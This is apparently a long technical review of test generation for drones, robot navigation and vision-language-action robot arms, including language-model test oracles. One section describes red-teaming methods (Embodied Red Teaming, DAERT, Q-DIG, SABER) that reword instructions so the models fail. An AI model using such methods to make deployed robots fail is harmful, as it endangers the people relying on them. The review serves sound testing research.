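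A surrogate model like this normally needs new training data for every mission. Shrinah and colleagues avoided this by using symmetry. If a stretch of the flight path and its boxes are rotated together, the drone faces the same arrangement in a different direction. They trained the model on one straight flight through the middle of the area. For any other mission, the program finds the stretch of path with the most room for boxes on both sides, then shifts and rotates it to match the training flight. It generates boxes there and moves them back into the original mission for the full simulation.

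In the first 100 rounds of the search, a random generator proposes scenarios and the program keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. In another 100 rounds, the program swaps in new scenarios that make the set more varied, as long as the predicted distance stays below 1.5 metres. The full simulator runs the scenarios on the list only after these 200 rounds.

Across three competition missions, 375 of 900 full simulations (42%) ended in a violation. The random generator that produced the training data caused 265 violations in 2,716 simulations, or about 10%. Shrinah and colleagues didn't run the random generator on the competition missions, so part of the difference could come from the flight paths. The random generator also sampled evenly across types of scenario, such as large or small boxes and wide or narrow passages, so it was not a naive baseline.

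The surrogate's 42% violation rate excludes the 2,716 simulations used to train it, which would take more than eleven days on one computer at six minutes each. If the random generator had achieved its 10% on the competition missions, it would have found about 353 violations in the same total of 3,616 simulations, compared with the surrogate's 375. On that assumption, the surrogate overtakes random generation only after about 830 simulations beyond its training set. Training it becomes more worthwhile with every new mission that can reuse it, which is why the symmetry matters.

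### Large errors and similar flights

The reuse was only partly successful. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Mission | Passes through the obstacle area | Prediction error | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training flight (held-out scenarios) | 1 | 0.50 m | about 10%, unfiltered |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
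| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

On CS5, the error is almost as large as the 1.5-metre limit. Shrinah and colleagues explain that the network was trained on a single pass through the area, while on CS2 and CS5 the drone returns and can meet the boxes again. The selection process may add to the error, because a program that keeps the lowest of many predictions will collect scenarios where the network's prediction is too low. This could explain why even CS4 has a larger error than the training flight. Even with inaccurate distances, the network can still be used as a screen if it picks out scenarios that are more dangerous than average, and it apparently did so on all three missions.

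The chosen scenarios led to rather similar flights. In 2026, the organisers cut the weight of failures in the ranking from three quarters to half and gave the freed quarter to a new score for flight-path diversity. Diversity in box layout still counted for a quarter. Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied box layouts on every mission but ranked third or fourth of four for flight-path diversity. RVSG had the same problem with its warehouse workers, whose tasks varied more than their movements.

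The score for varied boxes was easy to raise by using small boxes. It divides the total ground covered by the average size of a box, then adds a bonus for variation in size. Forty equal boxes that don't overlap score 40 whatever their size, and small boxes overlap less often than large ones. The search maximised this score and produced comparatively small boxes, which Shrinah and colleagues suspect caused only slight detours.

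### The 2026 entrants and language models

*UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), the official record, covers four missions. Shrinah and colleagues compared their method with the 2026 generators on the three missions that appeared in every edition:

| Generator | Violations / scenarios evaluated | Failure score | Final rank value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 / 56 | 47.68 | 5.50 |
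| Surrogate method | 58 / 60 | 31.93 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 / 60 | 16.90 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 / 53 | 20.69 | 9.75 |

Intelligent-UAV-Gen came first. It caused fewer violations than the surrogate method but had a higher failure score, so its flights must have come closer to the boxes, been shorter or involved fewer boxes. TLQD produced by far the most varied flights. Shrinah and colleagues don't explain how either entrant works, so their comparison doesn't show whether either used a language model in 2026.

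The surrogate method did not enter the competition, but Shrinah and colleagues calculate that it would have won by wide margins in 2024 and 2025. They had the advantage of knowing the missions beforehand. They also ran their own simulations, whereas the rivals' results came from the organisers' files. This may have raised the method's number of confirmed violations, because a violation is more likely to recur on the computer that first produced it.

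*SaFliTe* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a language model to existing generators on the 2024 benchmark. The model judges how promising a scenario is, given the system's state and a safety objective stated in words. With it, DeepHyperion-UAV generated 234.5% more scenarios that caused violations, CAMBA 33.3% more and TUMB 17.8% more. These percentages depend on how many scenarios each generator produced to begin with. In the 2024 results that Shrinah and colleagues rescored, DeepHyperion, which had the largest gain, submitted only 34 scenarios over three missions, while CAMBA submitted 80 and TUMB 318.

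SaFliTe's language model, like the neural network, decides which scenarios to simulate in full. The network first needs thousands of completed flights, while a language model can start from a written description. Testing both on the same missions, with scenarios from the same random generator, would show how much less accurate the language model is.

### AutoSimTest: missions and weather from written requests

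The competition varies only the boxes, but a real drone also has to cope with wind, fog, poor satellite reception and many kinds of mission. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, in which several language-model agents prepare tests for these conditions and analyse the results. The agents use Phi-3, a family of small open models from Microsoft.

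A developer types a request, such as to test whether a drone can track a missing person. The scenario agent searches a collection of 205 reports of real drone incidents for relevant cases. It then writes a description of the surroundings, the mission and the properties to test. For the missing-person request, it described a dense forest with fog, light rain and changing light, where the drone has to search for a hiker and avoid obstacles. A person reviews the description and can ask for changes.

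Two other agents turn the approved text into files. One sets up the simulator's weather and the drone's starting point, and the other writes the mission with its waypoints and altitudes. A program checks both against fixed rules, such as a maximum altitude of 400 feet, and returns any errors for correction. After the flight, an analysis agent picks relevant measurements from the log and plots them, and a vision-language model describes what the plots show.

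AutoSimTest doesn't search for violations. The flight results never go back to the scenario agent, so it can't make the next test harder for the drone being tested. The properties don't work as objective functions either. Duvvuru and colleagues describe flying only one scenario, in which a drone patrols New York in a wind of 15 metres per second, and its property is "flight stability in wind", without a limit. They ran it with both PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, and showed that the files worked without manual changes. They don't report whether either drone was stable enough.

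### What Duvvuru and colleagues measured

The evaluation concerned the quality of the text and files. The scenario agent wrote 25 scenarios, five for each of five uses such as package delivery and farming. Two of the researchers rated all 25 as relevant and useful. Duvvuru and colleagues report a perfect score of 1 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

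When both raters answer yes every time, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal 1, so kappa becomes 0/0 and is undefined. The ratings also can't show whether the raters would have recognised a bad scenario.

All 25 pairs of mission and simulator files passed the automatic checks, but the missions were for hypothetical drones, so the checks tested the files' format and not their effect on a flight. Another language model scored how well the scenario agent had used the incident reports, giving scores between 0.6 and 0.9. The average overlap between scenarios for the same use, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.24 for search and rescue to 0.54 for package delivery. The two researchers noticed that many scenarios had a "similar flavor". A drone may have to do much the same thing to avoid obstacles in a flood as in smoke, even though the descriptions differ.

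Duvvuru and colleagues tested the analysis agent on seven flights, each with a different injected sensor failure, and it identified all seven failures. The test was narrow, however. They asked the agent about properties of the sensor that had failed, such as peak acceleration when the accelerometer was faulty. The set also contained no healthy flights, so an agent that reported a fault every time would have scored just as well.

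Four drone developers tried the system in interviews. They liked the automatic plots, which gave them a place to start in a log with hundreds of measurements. The three who used the scenario agent found its scenarios realistic but said current simulators can't reproduce many of their details. For example, the agent proposed a river rescue with a drowning person, whose movements AirSim can't simulate.

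### Six months of generated tests at ANYbotics

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* addresses whether generated obstacle courses help engineers. The researchers took three months to adapt and integrate Surrealist for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics.

The researchers began with five simple courses, such as a corridor, a pair of cylinders and an L-shaped passage. Surrealist moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. The robot failed if it ran out of time or its safety layer stopped it just before a collision. They generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, A, and ran the same tests on a newer program, B. They then generated 422 more against B.

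| Program | Tests generated against | Reached the goal | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Program A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either went in too close and triggered a safety stop, or did not enter and ran out of time looking for another route. The second row alone would exaggerate B's advantage, because the search had selected those tests to be hard for A. B still did far better in the third row, which corrects for this.

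The fall from 71.2% to 68.3% is weak evidence for the researchers' view that Surrealist can find the weaknesses of a particular program. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, as large as the difference. On one of the five courses, B succeeded more often in the tests generated against it (89.8% compared with 69.2%). The researchers also didn't test random obstacles for comparison, so we can't tell from the 40.3% how much the search added.

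ANYbotics then used the system for six months on its own navigation software. Engineers generated tests against the current release and reran them on four candidates for the next one. When field trials revealed two new kinds of failure, they had more tests generated to reproduce them. The results are confidential, but all eight engineers who completed a survey rated the system effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it themselves. One said they would not release navigation software without it.

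All eight chose regression testing, or rerunning old tests to check that a new version hasn't introduced faults, as one of its most useful applications. Five also chose exploratory testing. Half considered test generation about as efficient as their previous methods and valued the automation more than the speed. They also wanted irregular and moving obstacles, realistic sensor noise and an easier way to turn a real failure into a starting course. A language model might help with that last task by drafting a course from an engineer's report.

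### The standard for a language-model generator

LLM-Falsifier's language-model calls took between 4 and 82 seconds each. That is short compared with a six-minute flight, so the delay is not the main obstacle to using a language model on the competition's missions. But in 82 seconds, the neural network can assess about 1,260 random scenarios, of which some 120 would cause violations if the 10% rate held. A single proposal from a language model has to be better than the best of those that the network can identify.

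The fairest test would put randomly generated boxes and boxes from a language model through the same screen. Each source would get 100 full simulations and three repeats of every violation. Shrinah and colleagues plan to combine a language model with their network. But the network may be inaccurate on unusual layouts, because it was trained only on pairs of boxes from the random generator.

A language model is more likely to help where there is no quick way to screen test scenarios before full simulation. For a new drone that will get only a few hundred simulations, training a surrogate may take more effort than it saves, and the existing network has no inputs for fog, gusts or a moving person. Even then, the 2025 winner would be hard to beat, because it needed no training data, only a rough simulator and one good idea about where to put two boxes. It might work better to have a language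 model suggest such an idea once and a random sampler place the boxes.

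## Robot arms that fail to reach the goal: VLAMotor, VLATest and FATE-VLA

Most of the requirements so far concerned what a robot must avoid on the way to its goal, such as a person, another car or a box. Researchers who test robot arms usually check only whether the arm completed its task, such as picking up a can. A violation then means a failed attempt, which may be harmless. Such failures may also be common, because many of these arms fail at simple tasks even when nobody is trying to make them fail.

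The arms in these studies run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which the model receives the instruction and the current image and outputs seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns, and one for whether it opens or closes. The arm moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats until the arm completes the task or reaches the step limit. Unlike the drone software, a VLA model has no separate route planner whose behavior a tester could study.

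VLA models vary greatly in size. RT-1-X, from Google DeepMind, has 35 million parameters and learned from about 160,000 recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA has 7.6 billion parameters. Its developers started with a language model and two image networks trained on general data, then trained the combination on robot demonstrations.

### Random scenes in VLATest

VLATest was one of the first automatic test generators for these models. Each scenario is a table with objects, a light and a camera. VLATest randomly chooses the type, position and orientation of the target object and any distracting objects, the number of distracting objects, the brightness, and the position and angle of the camera. A hand-made list excludes impossible combinations, such as an apple inside a Coke can.

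Wang and colleagues used four tasks, each with an exact rule for success:

- Pick up an object: lift the right one at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.
- Move one object near another: bring it within 5 centimetres.
- Put one object on another: leave it there in a stable position.
- Put one object into another: get it completely inside.

The simulator records where every object is, so a program can check these rules without using a language model as a judge.

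Seven models attempted 1,000 random scenes for each task, with up to three distracting objects and normal light and camera settings. On average, they succeeded in 12.8% of the scenes for picking up an object, 6.0% for moving one object near another, 1.2% for putting one object on another and 0.5% for putting one object in another. The best result on any task was 34.4%.

Wang and colleagues then reran the 1,434 successful attempts under changed conditions. When they varied the brightness by a factor of up to 20, 61% still succeeded. When they moved the camera by up to 5 centimetres and turned it by up to 5 degrees, only 34% did. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an arm that succeeds once can fail when it tries the same scene again.

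### How VLAMotor chooses tests

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looks for scenes in which a VLA model fails, then uses those failures to retrain it. From a pool of random VLATest scenes, it tries to pick those in which the model is most likely to fail. A language-model agent does part of the retraining but doesn't generate the tests.

For each scene in the pool, it records the network's internal state just before the network outputs an action. This state is a long list of numbers that combines the image and the instruction. VLAMotor finds the training examples with the most similar states and checks whether the demonstrator took the same action in them. Closer examples count for more:

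weight of an example = exp(−distance/τ)

support for an action = (weights of the examples that show it) / (weights of all the nearest examples)

uncertainty = (support for the best-supported other action) / (support for the model's action)

The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the model is about to move the gripper left, and the three nearest examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the gripper moved down in the first two and left in the third, support is 0.8 for down and 0.2 for left, so the uncertainty is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For models that output continuous values, VLAMotor uses the negative logarithm of a similar support value. With a budget of 100 tests, VLAMotor selects the 100 most uncertain scenes, removes some that the network represents in nearly the same way, and replaces them with the next most uncertain.

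Liao and colleagues explain that the model is more likely to fail in scenes far from its training data, but their formula doesn't measure how far away a scene is. If every example were further away by the same amount, all the weights would shrink by the same factor, and dividing them by their sum would cancel it. A scene unlike anything in the training data can therefore get a low uncertainty score if the nearest examples happen to show the model's action. The score measures disagreement with those examples, which may also predict failure but isn't the explanation the paper gives.

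After a failed run, the agent, which uses GPT-5-mini, describes what went wrong and puts together a repair from 16 prepared skills, such as locating the object again, changing the gripper width and retrying the grasp. Conventional motion software carries out the repair in the simulator. If the repair works, the recording becomes a training example; otherwise, the agent receives feedback and tries again.

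A successful repair also validates the test, because it shows that the arm could reach the goal in that scene and that the failure came from the model. Checking whether a collision was avoidable plays a similar role in driving tests.

### 1,108 failures in 1,200 tests

Liao and colleagues tested RT-1-X, OpenVLA and a newer model, π0.5, on VLATest's four tasks, with 100 tests of each model on each task. The models failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests, or 92.3%.

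We can learn little about the test generator from that number until we know how often the same models fail on random scenes. Selecting scenes with a 92% failure rate is a great success if the model fails in 10% of random scenes, but achieves nothing if it already fails in 92% of them.

The earlier VLATest study provides this figure for two of the models. The table compares failure rates on VLATest's 1,000 random scenes per task with those on VLAMotor's 100 selected scenes.

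| Task | RT-1-X: random / VLAMotor | OpenVLA: random / VLAMotor |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 80.5% / 85% | 94.1% / 91% |
| Move near | 94.2% / 86% | 87.3% / 82% |
| Put on | 97.7% / 100% | 97.9% / 100% |
| Put in | 99.6% / 91% | 98.9% / 88% |
| Average | 93.0% / 90.5% | 94.6% / 90.3% |

In five of the eight cases, the models failed less often on VLAMotor's scenes than on random ones. The selection is unlikely to have made the tests easier, so the two studies probably set up the models or the simulator differently.

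Liao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, giving VLATest and VLAMotor 800 tests each on these two models. The models failed 669 of VLATest's random scenes (83.6%) and 723 of VLAMotor's (90.4%). If the runs were independent, this gain of 6.8 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But the failure rate on VLATest's scenes was ten percentage points lower than in the original VLATest study, which used the same models and tasks. This difference is unexplained, and it is larger than VLAMotor's gain.

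VLAMotor had a clearer advantage in variety. Its target objects covered 82.7% of the possible positions on the table, compared with 63.8% for VLATest. Both papers call this measure trajectory coverage, but it only records where the target object was, not how the arm moved or why it failed. (Wang and colleagues measured 62% to 66% for 100 random scenes, so the objects were probably placed in much the same way in both studies.)

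### The missing figure for π0.5

π0.5 failed 385 of its 400 tests, more than either of the older models. Liao and colleagues have no random baseline for it, because VLATest doesn't support it.

The nearest figure for π0.5's ordinary performance comes from *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of ten tasks from LIBERO, a different simulated benchmark, and it then completed 96.8% of its attempts at those tasks. This shows that π0.5 can be very reliable on tasks it has been fine-tuned for, but not how it would perform on random VLATest scenes.

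VLAMotor may have found exactly the scenes that π0.5 can't handle, or π0.5 may not have been properly adapted to the simulated arm. The original π0.5 failed all 80 attempts in a test on a physical arm, which makes the second explanation more plausible. If a model never succeeds, a tester can't tell a difficult scene from an easy one. Running π0.5 on a few dozen random scenes in the same set-up would have shown whether it could do the tasks at all.

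After retraining, π0.5 improved substantially, succeeding in 46 of the same 80 physical tests. In simulation, the three retrained models passed 683 of 1,200 tests, compared with 92 before. That comparison is less reliable because the retrained models faced newly generated scenes, while the originals had faced scenes selected to make them fail. Liao and colleagues also didn't retrain a model on successful recordings from ordinary scenes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using failures and how much from extra practice in the simulator.

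### FATE-VLA: learning where failures occur

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) ran random scenes on every model they tested. Their generator, which doesn't use a language model, combines a method for spreading out the tests with a surrogate model that predicts failures.

Adaptive random testing spreads out the tests. The program draws several random scenes and runs the one least like any scene it has already run. Suppose earlier tests placed a can 10 and 40 centimetres from the edge of the table, and the new candidates are at 15 and 25 centimetres. The first is 5 centimetres from the nearest earlier position and the second is 15, so the program runs the second. In FATE-VLA, the distance also accounts for the object's type and orientation.

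Adaptive random testing ignores whether earlier scenes failed. FATE-VLA adds a random forest, a set of 150 decision trees whose predictions are combined. The forest learns from the completed runs which objects, positions and orientations tend to cause failures, and the program retrains it after every run. Each candidate then gets a score:

score = α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (scaled distance from earlier scenes)

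The weight α is the share of the budget already used, up to a maximum of 0.85. Suppose candidate A has a failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while B has 0.4 and 0.9. After 20 of 200 runs, α is 0.1, and B scores higher, at 0.85 to A's 0.27. After 170 runs, α is 0.85, and A scores higher, at about 0.80 to B's 0.48. The search explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

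Kanwal and colleagues also tried a simpler version. It sorts the candidates by distance, starting with the most unusual, and runs the first one that the forest predicts will fail.

The experiments used only the pick-up task, with seven objects, because VLA models usually do best on it. Each search had 200 runs and was repeated ten times. The table gives the median failure rates.

| Model | Random | Diversity only | Weighted score | Sorted candidates |
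|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 68.8% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

Diversity alone added at most 1.5 percentage points, and almost all the gain came from predicting failures. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 model had a success rate of 64.4% on random scenes, 34.7% on scenes from the sorted version, and 37.2% on scenes from the weighted-score version. The model was the same in all three cases, so the two lower rates are not estimates of how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

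These gains already account for the runs needed for training, because the forest learned only from runs within each 200-run budget. The neural network for drone tests, by contrast, needed 2,716 simulations before it could select anything. The forest could learn from so few runs partly because the scenes were simple, with one of seven objects on a small area of table.

OpenVLA's failure rate of 95.3% on random scenes is close to the 94.1% that Wang and colleagues found for picking up objects. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use a complex test generator on a model this weak. The same objection applies to VLAMotor's comparison with VLATest, since half of those tests used OpenVLA, and RT-1-X performed hardly better.

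### More failures, but of which kinds?

If a model can't grasp a spoon, the forest will soon learn to choose scenes with a spoon.

The sorted version shows some signs of this. On GR00T, it found failures with 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random testing. The weighted score avoided the problem and reached 97.1%, but its failure rate was slightly lower.

Kanwal and colleagues also measured how much of the table the failures covered. On GR00T, this share rose from 78.2% with random scenes to 83.0% with the sorted version. But the sorted version produced about 131 failures per search, compared with about 71 for random testing. More failures would normally cover more positions, so the small increase doesn't show that the failures were more varied. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method would be a better test of variety.

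Some of the failures may also come from positions that are awkward for any controller. VLAMotor's agent attempts failed scenes with conventional motion software, but Kanwal and colleagues didn't do this. Combining the two methods would be useful, because FATE-VLA's search could find the failures and VLAMotor's repair step could show which were preventable.

### Changing the words instead of the scene

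A VLA model can also fail because of how someone phrases the task. To test this, researchers change only the instruction and keep the scene and the rule for success the same. Language models are well suited to generating these tests because they can reword an instruction in many ways.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write challenging instructions from an image of the scene and a short name for the task. In the closed-loop version, the instructions that made the robot fail go into the next prompt as examples. At each step, GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, and the program uses the most varied set.

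In their test of OpenVLA, the arm picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of attempts with the benchmark's own instruction, but in only 30.8% with GPT-4o's instructions. Both rates come from the same 25 starting positions, and GPT-4o received no feedback. The baseline rate depends on which scenes are considered ordinary. In the VLATest and FATE-VLA studies, the same model picked up the target in only about 5% of random scenes.

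On another benchmark, CALVIN, the model 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% with those from Embodied Red Teaming. Simple paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered its success rate to about 67%, so rewording without a targeted search was enough to cause more than half of the 37-point drop.

Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, used reinforcement learning to train a generator, rewarding it for instructions that make the simulated robot fail. Such a generator tends to repeat one kind of attack, so their method, DAERT, favours a wide range of wordings that cause failure. In experiments with π0 and OpenVLA, it reduced average task success from 93.33% to 5.85%, so weak models can't explain the high failure rate here.

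*SABER* (2026) restricted the generator to small, plausible edits and found a much smaller effect. Task success fell by an average of 20.6% across six VLA models. When used for other goals, the generator increased the number of actions the robot took by 55% and the number of constraint violations by 33%. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast with DAERT suggests that the result depends heavily on how much the new wording is allowed to differ from the original.

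### Keeping a reworded task fair

A new instruction can make a robot fail for the wrong reason. It may describe a different task, ask for something impossible or use words that no user would choose. Each project handles this problem differently.

Embodied Red Teaming relies mainly on its prompt to get suitable instructions from GPT-4o. The image shows which objects are present, the task name limits what the model may ask for, and the prompt requires correct instructions similar to those a human might give. The instructions can still be wrong. For a task that involves pushing an object into a drawer, Karnik and colleagues list an instruction to find the drawer and "open it fully". A robot that did only this would fail the task. Elsewhere, they discuss the same sentence as an instruction for opening a drawer, so it may be mislabeled in the list.

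Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten versions of each standard instruction, and two of the researchers confirmed that every version meant the same as the original. With the new wording, average success at picking up an object fell from 12.8% to 8.6%. OpenVLA's success rate didn't fall, but at 5.9% it had little room to.

Failure First, a website on AI safety research, describes three automatic filters that DAERT uses in its summary of the paper. The first rejects badly formed text, the second requires the new instruction to have a similarity in meaning of at least 0.6 to the original, and the third limits the instruction to 50 words.

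These filters still allow considerable changes. In one example, a ten-word instruction to put the milk in the basket becomes a 29-word one that also tells the robot to "orient it correctly for insertion" and to leave other objects undisturbed. A robot that obeyed would still pass, so the test is feasible, but the instruction now describes a harder task. A similarity score can also miss a small change that matters, such as "left" instead of "right".

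Srikanth and colleagues build a safeguard into the objective function of their generator, Q-DIG. They run each instruction several times and calculate

score = (success rate) × (1 − success rate)

An instruction scores 0 if the robot always fails or always succeeds with it, and gets the highest score, 0.25, if the robot succeeds half the time. If the robot sometimes succeeds, the task must be possible and the instruction can't be complete nonsense to it. Q-DIG keeps the best instruction it finds in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or needless detail, much as MAP-Elites keeps one scenario per cell.

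However, some of the most serious faults score 0. An ordinary sentence that makes the robot fail every time gets the same score as an impossible request.

Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people to rank instructions from three generators by how human they sounded. Q-DIG had the best average rank, at 1.67, followed by simple paraphrases at 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming at 2.24. On the LIBERO tasks, Q-DIG's instructions reduced the success rate of π0.5 from 96.8% to 67.5% and that of a fine-tuned OpenVLA from 97.4% to 63.9%. The researchers then tried four Q-DIG instructions on a physical arm that had to push a Coke can. The arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the original wording. With the four new wordings, it succeeded in zero, five, eight and ten of ten attempts.

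Instruction tests also need to check whether the model uses the instruction at all. Srikanth and colleagues left out a group of LIBERO tasks in which each starting scene belonged to only one task, because the models could solve them from the image alone. According to Failure First, Tong and colleagues excluded π0.5 because it succeeded even without a real instruction. In the tasks Srikanth and colleagues used, all ten goals share the same starting scene, so π0.5 had to rely on the words, and changing them affected its results.

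## Deciding whether a test failed: VISOR and MANGO

In the robot-arm studies, a program checked the object positions recorded by the simulator to decide whether an attempt had succeeded. Someone has to write such a check for every task, and some faults, such as a shaky grip, are hard to put into a formula. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as test oracles, either to judge each run or to write the checks.

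### Why a search collects the oracle's mistakes

As with the traffic-law checkers, false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the oracle detects all 20 but also flags 5% of the other 980. That adds 49 false alarms, so only 29% of the reported failures are real.

A closed-loop search can make this much worse. With random sampling, the oracle's mistakes appear only as often as they naturally occur, but a generator with feedback returns to the kinds of scene where failures were reported. Suppose all 49 false alarms came from scenes with a transparent cup, which the oracle nearly always gets wrong. If the generator uses half of its next 1,000 runs to test transparent cups, the oracle will report almost 500 failures that never happened. FATE-VLA's random forest, which is trained on earlier verdicts, would pick up such a pattern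 quickly.

Missed failures have the opposite effect. They look like passes, so the search moves away from the scenes where they occur.

### VISOR: judging a recording

*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle et al., 2026) uses a VLM to judge videos of simulated robot arms. The model receives the frames in order and the arm's instruction, such as "Pick up the orange", and answers "Successful" or "Failure". Given a second prompt, it rates the quality of the movement as high, medium or low, using a written rule for each level. Neither prompt includes example videos, because they would have made the input about nine times as long.

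The 1,032 videos show three vision-language-action models attempting VLATest's four tasks, and half of the attempts succeeded. In a small trial of six VLMs, the four open models classified every video as a success, so a search that relied on them would never have found a failure. Saurabh and colleagues used the other two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, for the main experiment and repeated each assessment ten times.

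They describe GPT as the more precise of the two because it rarely called a failed attempt successful. But their precision and recall figures treat success as the result to detect, while a tester is looking for failures. The table recalculates the figures with failure as the result to detect, using the sample's equal numbers of successes and failures.

| Task | GPT: false alarms / missed failures | Gemini: false alarms / missed failures |
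|---|---|---|
| Move near | 75% / 5% | 27% / 57% |
| Pick up | 46% / 16% | 16% / 54% |
| Put in | 26% / 2% | 35% / 18% |
| Put on | 25% / 3% | 13% / 42% |

The lowest false-alarm rate is Gemini's 13% on the "put on" task, which is still more than twice the 5% in the example above. If 20 of 1,000 runs were failures, Gemini would find about 12 of the failures and raise about 128 false alarms.

Missed failures matter more when the arm fails often. OpenVLA failed to pick up the object in about 95% of random scenes. At the error rates in the table, judging such an arm with Gemini would give a failure rate of about 45%, and judging it with GPT would give about 82%.

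Some of the disagreement may come from the prompt. VLATest counts two objects as near each other if they are within 5 centimetres, but VISOR's prompt gives only the instruction, which doesn't specify a distance. That could explain why GPT rejected three quarters of the successful attempts at this task.

Saurabh and colleagues also watched videos that the models had misjudged. The models often accepted attempts that were almost finished, or in which the arm made the right kind of movement without completing the task. They also accepted some attempts with the wrong object, such as a Coca-Cola can placed in the basket instead of a Pepsi can.

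### Confidence and quality ratings

VISOR measures uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A tester could then send uncertain cases to a person and accept the model's answers for the rest, provided the model is less confident when it is wrong.

Both models were almost always confident in their verdicts. On the "move near" task, Gemini gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.99%, although about 42% of its verdicts were wrong. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error was at most 0.31 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The verdicts also changed little between the ten repetitions, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same model would remove few errors.

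Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the votes of different models. If a run counted as a failure only when both models flagged it, and their errors were independent, the false-alarm rate on the "put on" task would fall to about 3%. This would still produce about 33 false alarms in the 1,000 runs, while catching 11 of the 20 real failures. The errors are probably not independent, since both models evaluate the same frames.

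The quality ratings were even less accurate. The models chose the right one of three levels in 19% to 48% of cases, and they did worse than random guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task. They often overlooked vibration, slight collisions and brief slips in the middle of a run. An exact check of the final positions also misses these faults, so detecting them was the best reason to use a VLM.

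VISOR could still save work as a first screen. On the "put on" task, GPT would flag about 268 of the 1,000 runs, and a person who watched only those would find 19 of the 20 failures. Each assessment takes seven seconds and costs about $0.03, or about $30 for the whole batch.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash are old models, but *FailBench* (September 2026), a broader test, also found serious limits. It compared 13 failure detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.77, and GPT averages about 0.75 on the same measure over VISOR's four tasks.

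The detectors did much better when an object's overall movement showed the result, and were close to guessing when the result depended on fine physical contact. Cropping the images to the relevant area improved the best detector by 2.3 percentage points. General-purpose VLMs beat purpose-built detectors, and training a model to detect failures sometimes made it worse on recordings from other sources.

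### MANGO: writing the check instead of the verdict

*MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write test oracles as programs before testing starts. An ordinary program then checks the simulator's data to determine whether each run failed. SLaFE divides the work the same way for traffic laws.

Most robot-arm benchmarks check only the final state. If a robot has to store a bottle in a fridge, the check is whether the bottle is in the fridge at the end. A failed run gives no indication of whether the robot dropped the bottle or never opened the door. MANGO breaks the task into steps and writes a condition for each. In a task that involves putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, it works as follows:

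1. It collects reusable actions from a set of instructions. Here it needs two, picking up an object and placing it in a container.
2. It writes a condition for each action, using functions that the simulator provides. An object counts as picked up if it is raised and in contact with the gripper, and as placed if it is inside the container.
3. It combines these into a plan for the whole instruction. The robot has to pick up each item before placing it, but may start with either.

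Each stage uses three kinds of agent. A generator writes a draft, one or more assessors look for particular faults, and a judge accepts the draft or sends it back with corrections. In the second stage, for example, an assessor objected to a condition that only required the object to be raised, because an object could be raised without being in the robot's grip. In the third stage, a program also tries to run the draft in the simulator.

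MANGO produced far more runnable oracles with that trial run than without it. Valle and colleagues tested MANGO on LIBERO_10, which has ten tasks for a robot arm, and RoboCasa Humanoid Tabletop, which has 24 household tasks for a humanoid robot. The simulator could run 79% of the finished oracles on the first benchmark and 93% on the second. Without the trial run, the shares fell to 47% and 4%, even though the language-model assessors still checked every draft. Many of those drafts referred to the wrong objects or to functions that didn't exist.

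MANGO took about 17 minutes to generate oracles for LIBERO_10 and 10 minutes for RoboCasa. Testers can then use the oracles on any number of runs without calling a language model.

### Agreement with hand-written oracles

Valle and colleagues took the oracles that ran and compared their verdicts with those of the benchmarks' hand-written checks of the final state. The verdicts matched in 91% of 2,814 runs.

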